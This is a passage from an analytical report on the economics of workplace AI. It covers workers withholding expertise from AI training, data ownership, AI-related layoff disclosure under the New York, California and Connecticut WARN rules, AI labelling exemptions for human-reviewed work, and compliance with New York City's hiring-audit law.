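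Those were statements about what people would do. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes a later experiment in which the same economists offered 971 survey-takers a real $10 bonus to let AI train on their past survey answers. Of those who had seen a video explaining how AI learns from such data, 41% turned down the bonus, compared with 25% of the others. Turning down $10 for old answers is much easier than refusing a manager, though, so the experiment is better evidence that people object to this training than that they would resist it at work.

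Many workers would learn something from an honest notice. Of the 1,039 workers surveyed, 82% said their employer tracked their performance, but fewer than half had received formal guidelines about what data it could collect or how it could use that data. About 60% had useful work information in the history of a personal AI account, which their employer can't normally see. Workers who hide their AI use may therefore also be hiding some material their employer would want to train AI.

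### A model of withheld expertise

Cullen and colleagues use a model of one firm and several workers over two periods to explain why workers hold back what they know. In each period, the firm bargains with each worker over her pay, and she then decides how much of her know-how to use where the firm can record it. Her output equals the know-how she reveals. The firm uses the first period's records to train an AI system, which it can fall back on in the second period if it and the worker can't agree on pay.

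Let θ be what a worker produces when she uses all her skill, α what the AI could produce in her place, and γ the share she wins in bargaining. Without AI, she earns γθ in each period. With AI, the firm loses only θ − α if she leaves, so her pay in the second period falls to γ(θ − α), or to zero if α is larger than θ.

Suppose a firm has three equally skilled workers. Each produces 100 per period and bargains for half of the output the firm would lose without her. Without AI, each earns 50. The firm then trains an AI system that copies one of them and can produce 80 in place of any of them. In the second period, each worker's pay falls to 10, half of the 20 the firm would now lose without her. Nobody has lost her job and output hasn't changed, but the firm keeps an extra 40 per worker.

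A worker who hides her methods while the other two work openly gains nothing, because the software can copy the other two. If they also hide their methods, hiding saves her 40. Whether workers withhold their expertise therefore depends partly on what they expect their teammates to do.

Withholding can leave both workers and the firm worse off. In the extreme case, where workers can hide everything at no cost, they all do so and produce nothing in the first period. The firm expects this and pays them nothing. Each worker earns 50 over the two periods instead of 100, and the firm's profit per worker falls by the same amount. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a firm can sometimes gain by committing not to train AI on its workers' data.

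This result depends on treating know-how and output as the same thing. In practice, an analyst can finish her report on time and still decline to document how she did it, so the firm loses training data but no current output. The survey evidence was stronger for this kind of withholding than for slower or worse work, so the immediate loss of output may be much smaller than in the model.

### Who should own the data?

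If workers owned the records of their work, they would have less reason to hide anything. Cullen and colleagues compare individual ownership, where each worker can sell her data or refuse to let it be used, with collective ownership, where workers bargain together over data and pay. The table continues the example and shows each worker's pay in the second period if everyone shared their methods in the first. The last column assumes that the AI can produce 120, more than any of the workers.

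| Who controls the data | AI can produce 80 | AI can produce 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train AI on it | 50 | 50 |
| The firm | 10 | 0 |
| Each worker separately | 10 | 0 |
| The workers together | 50 | 60 |

Individual ownership gives the workers nothing here, because the firm can turn any one of them down and copy the other two. Each worker who sells also weakens her colleagues' bargaining position. When the three bargain together, they win half of the total output, because if they refuse, the firm has neither workers nor AI. If the AI can produce 120 per job, each worker gets 60 and the firm earns 60 per job, more than the 50 it would earn without AI.

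Workers themselves preferred individual ownership of their data. Roughly two-thirds of those who had seen the video about training liked that idea, while just under half liked collective ownership or a ban on using work data for AI. They may not have considered how their colleagues selling data would affect their own pay. They may also distrust their colleagues, which the model leaves out.

The case for collective ownership is strongest when workers know much the same things. A salesperson who alone understands the firm's largest client might do better on her own, because the firm can't copy her knowledge from anyone else. Her colleagues would have to decide how much more than an equal share to give her. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that differences in what members' data is worth could divide a union.

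A union also controls only its own members' data. The AI system in the call centre had learned from recorded calls and managers' advice at similar firms, so the collectors couldn't have stopped it by withholding their own calls. Industry-wide bargaining would partly solve this problem, but it is much harder to organise.

The law is another obstacle, because US employers generally own what their staff produce at work. A record of someone's expertise also usually contains the employer's information. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes the resulting AI resource as jointly produced, because it mixes workers' judgement with company data, client obligations and work the employer paid for. If a lawyer left a firm and asked it to remove her reasoning from its drafting assistant, the firm might be unable to separate that reasoning from confidential facts about clients, or even to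 find it.

Unions have so far bargained mostly for narrower protections. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), unions of nurses, public employees and professional athletes are among those negotiating for notice of, and limits on, automated management and surveillance tools. Danielle Li, an economist who co-wrote *Labor as Capital*, has called for workers to receive compensation and "clearer rights over the data generated by their work", in a Financial Times article quoted by MIT News.

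Notice may matter most because it gives workers leverage. In the example, when the AI can produce 120, a firm that owns the data of unsuspecting workers earns 120 per position, so it has no reason to accept the 60 it would earn under collective ownership. It might accept if workers knew about the training and could withhold their methods until it agreed to share the gains.

### What employers gain from silence

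An employer that introduces AI quietly avoids these reactions for as long as nobody finds out. Suppose a call centre's monthly output is 100 with human feedback, 107 with disclosed AI feedback and 113 with undisclosed AI feedback, roughly as in the experiment by Tong and colleagues. If the staff find out, suppose output drops to 90 for the rest of the year. Compared with disclosure, hiding the AI then adds 6 a month to output before the discovery and subtracts 17 a month afterwards. The secret would have to last almost nine months for hiding the AI to raise the year's total output. The 90 is a guess, but Schilke and Reimann found that exposure damages trust more than disclosure does.

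Secrets like this are hard to keep, and the finance company probably helped to hide the false labels by prohibiting collectors from sharing their feedback with coworkers. From December 2027, EU employers will have to tell staff about software that evaluates their performance, so secrecy may also be illegal there.

To reduce the damage from disclosure, Tong and colleagues recommend that employers explain what the AI is for and what it covers. That may help if workers have misunderstood the system, but telling volunteers that their AI judge valued sympathetic messages did not make them more motivated. Evidence that the AI's ratings are accurate would address the volunteers' main doubt more directly, but Abel and colleagues didn't test that.

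Reassurance is less likely to work on a worker who fears she is training her replacement, because she may be right. In the model, the firm can't commit to future pay, so an announcement changes nothing. An employer could pay her for the data now, or sign an agreement that limits how it may use the recordings and that a union can enforce. Either would cost more than an announcement, but she wouldn't have to rely on the company's word about what it will do once the software can do her job.

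## Do employers report it when AI replaces jobs?

New York State has asked employers since March 2025 whether automation contributed to their mass layoffs, and for at least the first year none of them said yes. Over the same period, companies across the United States publicly blamed AI for tens of thousands of job cuts. Employers face different consequences for these two kinds of statement. A layoff notice is a legal form about particular jobs, while a company talking to reporters or shareholders can choose how much credit to give AI.

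### New York's checkbox

WARN notices, named after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, give workers time to look for another job or retrain and let officials know where help will be needed. The federal act covers employers with at least 100 employees and requires 60 days' notice. New York's own act requires 90 days and, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, covers employers with 50 or more employees.

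Many layoffs still fall below New York's thresholds for notice. According to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), an employer must give notice if, within 30 days, it lays off at least 25 full-time employees for more than six months and they make up at least 33% of the staff at the site. It must also give notice of any layoff of 250 or more employees, a plant closing, and some relocations and cuts in working hours.

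| | Employers covered | Mass layoff that requires notice | Notice period | Question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law | 100 or more employees | At least 50 workers at one location | 60 days | None |
| New York | 50 or more employees | 25 full-time workers who make up 33% of a site, or any 250 | 90 days | A checkbox, since March 2025 |
| California | Sites with 75 or more people | 50 employees within 30 days | 60 days | Detailed information, from January 2027 |

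Governor Kathy Hochul announced in January 2025 that she would have the state's Department of Labor amend the WARN regulations to cover AI, according to Clark and Foreman's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. The employment lawyer Michael Jakowsky said in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* that the aim was to get "some sort of a handle on what's going on behind the scenes". Two months later the department added a question to its form about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must also name the technology. The wording covers much more than generative AI, so a warehouse that replaced packers with sorting machines should tick the box too.

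Nearly a year later, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. None gave AI as a reason. The employers cited economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or a move. No notice had yet cited AI by mid-May 2026, when National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reviewed the first year. In December, Giella wrote that no notice had cited AI "in the year since" the change, but the question was by then 21 months old, so she may have been repeating the spring count. The evidence for the second half of 2026 is therefore weaker than for the first year.

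### What companies announced

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). From January to November, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

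The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. They attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May (CME Group, 2026) and 20,992 in November, more than 16 times October's number, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's figures. May and November together account for 42% of the eleven-month total, so a few large announcements probably make up much of it. Even in November, employers attributed more cuts to market and economic conditions (33%) than to AI (28%).

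Technology companies such as Block, Snap and Atlassian blamed AI for large cuts earlier in 2026. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, told Giella that in November the companies citing AI also included consumer products makers and insurers. He said they tied it to long-term plans for how work gets done.

The reported share is larger when AI only has to be a contributing cause. SkillSyncer, which also tracks layoffs, had recorded 267 layoffs by 1 July 2026, eliminating more than 185,000 jobs, and AI or automation was cited as a contributing cause in 56% of the layoffs (National Law Review (2026)). That figure can include layoffs for which the company gave a different main reason. It is also a share of layoffs, while Challenger's 21% is a share of jobs.

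### Why the two records disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different years. The first year of New York filings ran mostly through 2025, when employers cited AI much less often than in 2026. US employers had announced about 1.1 million job cuts by early December 2025, according to Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025), and the 54,694 that employers attributed to AI were about 5% of that total. If New York had followed the national pattern for 2025, AI would have accounted for roughly 1,400 of the 28,300 workers in its notices, rather than the nearly 6,000 that the 2026 share of 21% would suggest.

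The records also count different events. A WARN notice covers a layoff with a date, a site and a number of people. Challenger counts announcements, and CME Group warns that the count doesn't separate cuts planned soon from those planned for later. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to reduce its product supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030. It could announce such a plan years before any state required a notice, and might never need to file one if enough people left on their own.

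New York's thresholds exclude some layoffs. At a site with 1,000 full-time workers, the 250-worker threshold is reached before the 33% threshold of 330, so an employer could lay off 249 people without filing a notice. California would require notice at 50. In July 2026 Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses, and the New York State Nurses Association said that AI-powered software was the direct cause, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). Twelve workers are too few for a mass layoff under New York's act, so the hospital would have had no state form on which to report AI as the cause, even if it agreed with the union.

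According to CME Group, Challenger's count draws on state labour departments' data on mass layoffs. Some layoffs may therefore appear in Challenger's count with the reason the company gave in public, and in state records with a different reason or none. An executive can truthfully tell shareholders that a reorganisation is part of an AI strategy and put "economic" on the notice, since most reorganisations have more than one cause.

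Employers may also care about who will read the answer. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes Sarah Rodehorst, who runs the HR software company, telling Bloomberg that she saw "real reputational risk in explicitly attributing a layoff to AI or automation". A company can tell investors about layoffs alongside growth and new products, but ticking the box links AI to a list of people who are losing their jobs. The first company to tick it in New York would make the news for that alone.

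### Three explanations for the empty boxes

The simplest explanation is that AI caused few mass layoffs in New York during that year. In an August 2025 New York Fed survey of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey, very few firms reported laying anyone off because of AI, although AI use had risen notably over the year. Firms were more likely to retrain staff. The survey is stronger evidence than the blank forms because a company risks little by reporting a layoff in a survey. But it still relies on what companies say about themselves, and it predates most of the AI cuts that Challenger has counted.

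If AI contributed to a layoff at one in every hundred New York employers that filed, the chance that it contributed at none of 162 employers would be about 20% (0.99 to the power of 162), so it would not be surprising if all of them truthfully reported none. If the rate were one in twenty, the chance would be about one in 4,000. One in twenty was roughly AI's share of the jobs cut nationally in 2025, but the share of employers that cut jobs because of AI was probably smaller because a few large companies announced many of the cuts. The zero for the first year could therefore be truthful. A zero for 2026 would be much harder to believe, with AI accounting for a fifth of announced cuts.

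The second explanation is under-reporting, and employers have strong incentives for it. Ticking the box gains an employer nothing and may attract reporters, give a union an argument and upset the remaining staff. It is hard to prove that an empty box is false, because the department can't see who or what does the work after the workers have left. But the evidence for under-reporting is circumstantial. Proving that a company under-reported would require both a WARN notice with an empty box and a record from inside the company showing that software took over the jobs. A count of blank forms or a general announcement about AI isn't enough.

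The third explanation is that employers don't know what the question means. The legislature did not change the WARN statute when the form changed, so National Law Review argues that employers may wonder whether they have to answer, though Gutstein and Uddin describe the checkbox as mandatory. Employers may also be unsure whether their software counts as "technological innovation or automation", or whether AI has to be the only reason. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, thinks that without specific guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". One bill in the New York State Senate would write the disclosure into the WARN Act.

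The question's vagueness gives cautious companies an excuse to leave the box empty, but it doesn't fully explain why 162 companies did so. The form asks whether technology contributed, so an HR manager who read it literally could tick the box for a layoff in which AI played a minor part. A vague question should produce some mistaken ticks as well as some mistaken blanks. The absence of any ticks suggests that employers who were unsure chose the answer that suited them, or that very few were unsure.

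A combination of few AI layoffs and some employers finding it convenient to stay silent probably explains the first year better than either cause alone. California's data is a little more reassuring than the national announcements. According to KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026), a new state tracker has so far shown no jump in unemployment claims from people in the occupations that AI is most likely to affect. Claims don't depend on what employers say about AI, though they leave out people who find new work quickly and graduates who never got a first job.

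### Blaming AI for other cuts

The public record can also overstate how many jobs AI replaces, because some employers engage in AI-washing, which means blaming AI for job cuts that had other causes. A software company that hired too many people in a boom has an embarrassing reason to dismiss 1,000 of them. Shareholders will expect lower revenue if the company says it lost customers, but they may expect the same revenue and lower costs if it says AI lets it do the same work with fewer people.

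Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who posts online as random walker, argues that the story of AI replacing software engineers seems to rest on AI-washed layoffs. Part of his evidence is that companies that publicly cite AI have not named it on New York's forms, where the law requires an answer. He concludes that their public statements are unreliable.

That inference holds only if the form is the more honest record, which is doubtful because employers have incentives to leave the box blank. Legal risk also doesn't always stop companies from disclosing that AI has replaced jobs. In its annual report to the US securities regulator, filed in June 2026, the software company Oracle wrote that deploying AI had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". Because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in such a document, this is good evidence that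 some people at Oracle lost their jobs because of AI. Oracle had let go of about 21,000 employees worldwide over the year, according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*, but it did not specify in the quoted sentence how many of those job losses were due to AI.

One way to test an employer's claim that AI replaced jobs is to ask for detail. Challenger and the labour-market data company Lightcast say an employer's plan must name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). A bank has a plausible case if it can list the loan checks its software now does, but if it only mentions "efficiency", it might be describing ordinary cost-cutting. Specific claims can be false too, but staff who did the work can contradict them.

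Most of the evidence on how investors react is about what executives expect them to like. In early 2024 Carol Tomé, chief executive of the parcel company UPS, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's 116-year history (Fortune (2024)). Her example was machine learning that lets salespeople put together proposals without asking pricing experts. A UPS spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly linked AI to the layoffs. Fortune said companies in this position do an "AI two-step" because they want to show investors savings without frightening everyone else.

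The UPS episode shows why a company might overstate AI's role to one audience and understate it to another, but not whether overstating it benefits the company. A share price might rise after an AI layoff simply because investors welcome lower costs. To find out whether blaming AI helps, a researcher would have to compare companies that announced similar cuts at similar times, some blaming AI and others blaming weak demand. Until someone does that, the idea that investors reward AI-washing is a reasonable guess.

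The true number of job cuts caused by AI could be higher or lower than the 142,393 Challenger counted. The count includes an unknown number of cuts that employers blamed on AI but that had other causes, a practice called AI-washing. It also leaves out an unknown number at companies that replaced staff with software and gave another reason, or none.

### What California will require

California has tried to make employers answer with more than a tick. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026, a month after the Assembly passed it by 56 votes to 15. It amends the state's own WARN act, and it applies when AI "or other automated technology" replacing or automating positions causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part". The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces, requires such an employer to add these details to its notice:

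- the number, occupation and work location of the layoffs that are substantially due to AI or automation
- the job functions of those workers that the technology will take over
- the specific category or type of system responsible
- the statement "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top

The notice goes to both workers and officials, so an employee can compare the listed functions with the work she did. The state's Employment Development Department must publish summaries of these notices with its regular WARN data and post a statewide summary every quarter. The employer does not have to name the company that supplied the software.

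Listing the number of jobs affected by AI lets an employer separate them from jobs cut for other reasons. Suppose a call centre dismisses 60 people because it lost a client and 40 more because it installed a chatbot. New York's form has one box for all 100. A California notice could report the 40 and describe the calls the chatbot will answer. The employer would first have to decide that 40 out of 100 makes AI a "substantial part" of the cause, a phrase the text doesn't define.

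An employer determined to hide AI's role in layoffs still could. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that SB 951 leaves the coverage thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged. The civil penalty for failing to give notice is at most $500 a day, or $30,000 over a full notice period. For most companies planning a mass layoff, that is less than the cost of a single worker, and someone would first have to show that the notice was incomplete. Employers' public statements to investors could provide evidence, for example if a company credits AI with savings on an earnings call and then leaves AI out of its notice.

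### The version that did not pass

Some summaries of SB 951 still describe a much stronger bill. GovBuddy's introduction, which it says it verified on 2 October, gives the notice period as 90 days, but the enacted text further down the same page gives 60. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) preserves the successive versions, which show how much weaker the bill became between March and August.

| | Early version | Enacted law |
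|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days, unchanged |
| Size of cut | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 employees within 30 days, at a site with 75 or more people |
| Part played by AI | Whole or primary cause | Whole cause or a substantial part of it |
| End of hiring for an occupation | Employer must notify the state | State must study the subject |
| Rights of displaced workers | First bid on other jobs at larger employers, and protection from dismissal during the notice period | None added |

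The early version would have created a separate law about displacement, with its own threshold for giving notice, which the employers' law firm Ogletree Deakins called notably low. Legislators cut the notice period to 60 days, then dropped the separate act and added the AI questions to notices that employers already had to give. A company that dismisses 30 people because of AI would have had to give notice under the early version but usually won't under the enacted law. Only the test of causation became broader, since AI now needs to be a substantial cause rather than the primary one.

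Reports also conflict on when the law starts. Giella gives July 2027, but KQED gives 1 January 2027. The enacted text supports KQED, because SB 951 sets no date of its own and the usual 1 January start applies. The July date may come from SB 947, the law on automated discipline and dismissal that Newsom signed the same day, which starts on 1 July 2027. An employer that gives notice in December 2026 of a layoff in February 2027 probably doesn't have to include the information SB 951 requires.

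The state may struggle to be ready. In May 2026 its Employment Development Department estimated that a broader draft of the bill would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run, and that changes to its computer systems could make a January start infeasible (California Legislature, *SB 951*, 2026). Employers' duty to report doesn't depend on the department's website, but the first quarterly summaries could be late or incomplete.

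### Connecticut and Congress

According to Giella, Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026, took effect in October. It also requires employers to address in their WARN notices whether the cuts are connected to the deployment of AI or to other technological changes. A connection is easier to establish than a substantial cause. For example, an insurer that dismissed claims staff after losing a contract and then gave their remaining work to software would probably have a connection to report in Connecticut, but in California it could argue that the lost contract was the real cause.

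US Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI, and the department would compile what they sent into a public report. In support of the bill, Hawley cited forecasts that AI could push unemployment to 10% or 20% within five years. Representatives Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs and Guam delegate James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026. Jacobs said it would also provide data on hiring, retraining and the risk of displacement.

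Under the state notices, a company can make its AI-related cuts in states that don't ask about them. A national report would remove that weakness, but employers could still answer dishonestly. Under either system, the employer decides whether AI was responsible, and the government has little means of checking.

### The unions' case and the employers' case

Unions want the data partly to plan for workers and partly to bargain. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 951, and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, presented it, along with three other new laws, as a way to keep workplace AI under human control. Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, who wrote the bill, said workers "deserve to know when those changes could impact their jobs". The data could also help policymakers, who lack reliable information about where AI contributes to layoffs, hiring freezes and the disappearance of whole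 occupations, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. With that data, a state could direct retraining money to the occupations and counties that need it.

Employers' groups object mostly to the legal test for whether AI caused a layoff. California's Chamber of Commerce expects the "substantial part" standard to bring years of litigation, according to Focal News' *California's New AI Layoff Disclosure Law Takes Effect Jan. 1* (2026). A retailer that loses sales, closes a support office and buys a chatbot in the same quarter may not know how much of the layoff the chatbot caused. Overstating the chatbot's role alarms remaining staff and shareholders, and a former employee may sue if the retailer understates it.

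The Chamber is right that the phrase is unclear, and the state could narrow it with guidance and worked examples. The low penalties make many lawsuits less likely, although a dispute over a notice could become part of a larger one over pay or dismissal. The unions' case is weaker on data quality. If employers choose not to report technology displacements, a quarterly summary showing none could lead legislators to conclude that workers don't need help. New York's count of zero can already be used to argue either that AI isn't replacing workers or that employers are hiding it.

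One New York bill would go much further, requiring employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state to give notice if AI or other automation eliminated jobs or cut hours amounting to 25% of total workforce time within twelve months. They would have to identify the supplier of the AI system. Affected workers would get 90 days of continued employment or equivalent pay, or a place in a retraining programme. An employer that wilfully broke the law could face a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, and one that failed to comply could lose access to state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years. These penalties might persuade companies to answer carefully, but would also give them more reason to argue that automation had nothing to do with the cuts.

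### Jobs that disappear without a notice

An employer can follow the rules and replace a large part of its staff with AI without ever filing a notice. Notices are required only for dismissals above a certain size within a short period, and companies can reduce staff in other ways.

The first is attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. Suppose a call centre has 200 staff and a fifth of them leave every year. If it buys a system that answers routine calls and stops hiring, it will have 160 staff after one year, 128 after two and about 102 after three. Nearly half of the jobs will have gone without anyone being laid off. The people who lose most are those who would have applied for those jobs, and no notice could reach them because no one knows who they are.

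In staged cuts, people do lose their jobs, but in groups too small to count. Under California's definition, a site with 600 employees could dismiss 40 every second month and cut 240 jobs in a year without reaching 50 in any 30-day period. Lichtenberg and Roytburg describe a warning from the jobs website Glassdoor about "forever layoffs", a steady series of small cuts that attracts few headlines but frightens office workers. Companies might stage cuts for many reasons, such as cash flow or not wanting to disrupt a busy season, but the effect on the record is the same. New York's proposed twelve-month window would catch more of these cases than a 30-day one does.

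The rules also don't cover some people who lose work. California's act counts people as employees only if they have worked for the employer for at least six of the previous twelve months. A recent hire doesn't count, and neither does a freelance translator whose client switches to software, even if that client was her main source of income. The act also excludes seasonal staff who understood when they were hired that the work was seasonal, and some workers in film, broadcasting and construction whose project has ended.

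Slower hiring may well be the main way that AI has reduced employment so far. In the New York Fed's survey, very few firms had laid anyone off because of AI, but some had scaled back hiring because of it, and others were recruiting people who could use it. The firms expected layoffs and hiring cuts to increase, especially for workers with degrees.

California's legislators dropped the duty to report a hiring freeze but kept the definition of a "technological cessation in hiring," which is a permanent end to hiring or contracting for an occupation wholly or partly because of AI or other automation, even if some people still do the job. For now, the definition only sets the scope of a study by the Employment Development Department, which must report to the legislature by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring and may recommend a notice requirement.

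New York's legislature has passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on the workers they displaced because of AI, the hours they cut and the vacancies they chose not to refill. They would also report the jobs and hours that AI added, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Unions including the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters were still urging Governor Hochul to sign the bill in late August.

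Annual reports would suit gradual job losses better than a notice tied to one layoff. A company that let its call centre shrink from 200 people to 102 over three years would have to explain the 98 unfilled jobs. It would still have to estimate how many people it would have hired without AI. Companies rarely write that number down, and a manager who wanted to report few jobs lost to AI could say she had expected fewer calls anyway.

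## How do disclosure duties change what employers and clients choose?

An employer that has to disclose AI use can comply, have a person review the AI's output if the rule exempts reviewed work, use less AI, argue that the rule doesn't apply, or ignore the rule. Customers and clients then respond by buying less, paying less or asking for partial refunds.

Companies in China have already tried several of these responses. The country's current labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover AI companies, the platforms that distribute content, and users. Nearly ten months later, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (ocpl, 2026) found that some AI companies complied. Others sold output without a watermark as a premium service, or left the watermark off by default in products for overseas users. Customers who pay extra to avoid a label presumably expect it to put them at a disadvantage.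 There was also a thriving market in watermark-removal tools for users who didn't want to declare AI content. Platforms missed some unlabelled AI videos and wrongly flagged some human creators.

### Reviewing the work to avoid the label

When a disclosure rule exempts AI work that a person has reviewed, a firm can lawfully leave the label off by having the work reviewed. California's AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025 according to the law firm BCLP, has such an exemption. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The law exempts any message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider" (California Legislature, 2024).

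The EU's exemption covers AI-generated text published to inform the public. The European Commission explained in its July guidelines what a firm must do to qualify.

| | California's AB 3030 | EU AI Act, Article 50(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Text that needs a label | AI-generated messages to patients about their clinical information | AI-generated or altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest |
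| Who must review it | A licensed or certified health care provider | Someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, or an editor with power to reject the text |
| What the reviewer must do | Read and review the message | Examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts |
| Further condition | None | A person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publication, with contact details that the public can easily find |

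California specifies who must read the message but not how carefully. A nurse who glances at an AI-drafted note about a blood test for five seconds before sending it can say that she read and reviewed it. The Commission doesn't require the reviewer to hold a licence, but it doesn't accept spell-checking, automated review or "cursory editorial approval" as sufficient. A publisher loses the exemption if its software substantially rewrites an article after the editor has approved it.

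Live AI phone calls are harder to exempt from disclosure than some other uses of AI. The Medical Board of California (2024), which disciplines doctors who break the rule, described the exemption as covering written messages. Nobody can review a live call in advance, so a clinic that automates its calls about test results will probably have to disclose the AI.

Consultants mostly fall outside the EU duty, because the Commission doesn't count advice to a single client as published text. If the client publishes a report about public services on its website, the report needs either a label or a proper review. The Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum, so a review in which nobody looked up the cited books would probably not count. Deloitte's report on welfare penalties would probably have needed a label under those rules.

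### What a review costs

In a made-up example, an online publisher uses AI to write an article that will earn €200 in advertising. Labelling the article as AI-written would cut its readership by 10%, which costs €20. An editor who earns €40 an hour could check the facts in 45 minutes, at a cost of €30, or skim the article in three minutes, at a cost of €2. One draft in twenty contains an error that costs the publisher €500 in complaints and corrections, or €25 per article on average. A proper check catches 80% of these errors, and a skim catches none.

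| | Editor's time | Lost advertising | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, no review | €0 | €20 | €25 | €45 |
| Fact-check, no label | €30 | €0 | €5 | €35 |
| Skim, no label | €2 | €0 | €25 | €27, plus any fine |

A publisher that follows the rules will check an article's facts, because the check costs €30 but saves €20 in errors and €20 in lost advertising. A publisher willing to break the rules will skim the article instead, unless it expects to pay more than €8 per article in fines. If the fine were €5,000 per article, the regulator would have to catch about one in 625 skimmed articles to make skimming unprofitable.

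The choice also depends on how much the article earns. An article that brings in €60 would lose €6 from a label, so labelling it would be cheaper than checking it. One that brings in €1,000 would lose €100, so the publisher would check it instead. Publishers would therefore tend to label articles that earn little, and readers might reasonably treat a label as a sign that nobody had checked the facts.

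Publishers have less reason to check facts when errors harm readers but not the publisher. Suppose a reader follows wrong diet advice and never complains, so the publisher loses nothing from the error. Checking the article costs €30 and labelling it costs €20. A law-abiding publisher would label the article and a careless one would skim it, but neither would check the facts.

### Is the review real?

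Readers can't tell whether an AI-drafted article was checked or only skimmed, because it carries no label either way. Patients in California likewise can't tell whether a doctor corrected an AI-drafted message, merely approved it, or wrote the message herself.

Epoch AI's survey found that US workers used two-thirds of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. That could mean the drafts were good or that people didn't read them closely. To tell which, a regulator would need other evidence, such as records of how long an editor had the text open, which sources she looked up and what she changed. The European Commission lets firms point to professional standards or sign a voluntary code of practice to support a claim to the exemption. Firms that don't sign may get more requests for information, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

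Even a skilled inspector can miss a sham review if it left tidy paperwork. An easier test is to look for errors that any real review would have caught. For example, an article that cites a non-existent court case is strong evidence that nobody checked its sources. But this test only catches bad work, so a publisher whose AI rarely makes mistakes could skip the review for years without leaving any sign.

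### Arguing that the rule doesn't apply

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, leaves employers to decide for themselves whether it covers them. It applies to software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such a tool must tell candidates, have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, and publish a summary of the results. The fine is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

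The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a bank gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each, the law applies. If the bank changes the weights to 35% for the score and 40% for the interview, the law no longer applies, even though the bank still uses the same software on the same applicants. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips says employers can properly consider themselves outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

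Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

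These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have notified candidates by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for any jobs. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that the law doesn't cover. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates.

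Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is one of the few documented cases of an employer narrowing its AI use because of a disclosure duty. In theory, others should also cut back. In the model by Wu and colleagues, a penalty for hiding AI use leads some creators to go back to working by hand.

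Several auditors told researchers that some of their clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private, even though the law covered the clients' tools. This could make financial sense for an employer, because the maximum fine for one violation over a year is about $547,500, while a published audit that suggests discrimination could help applicants win a larger sum in court.

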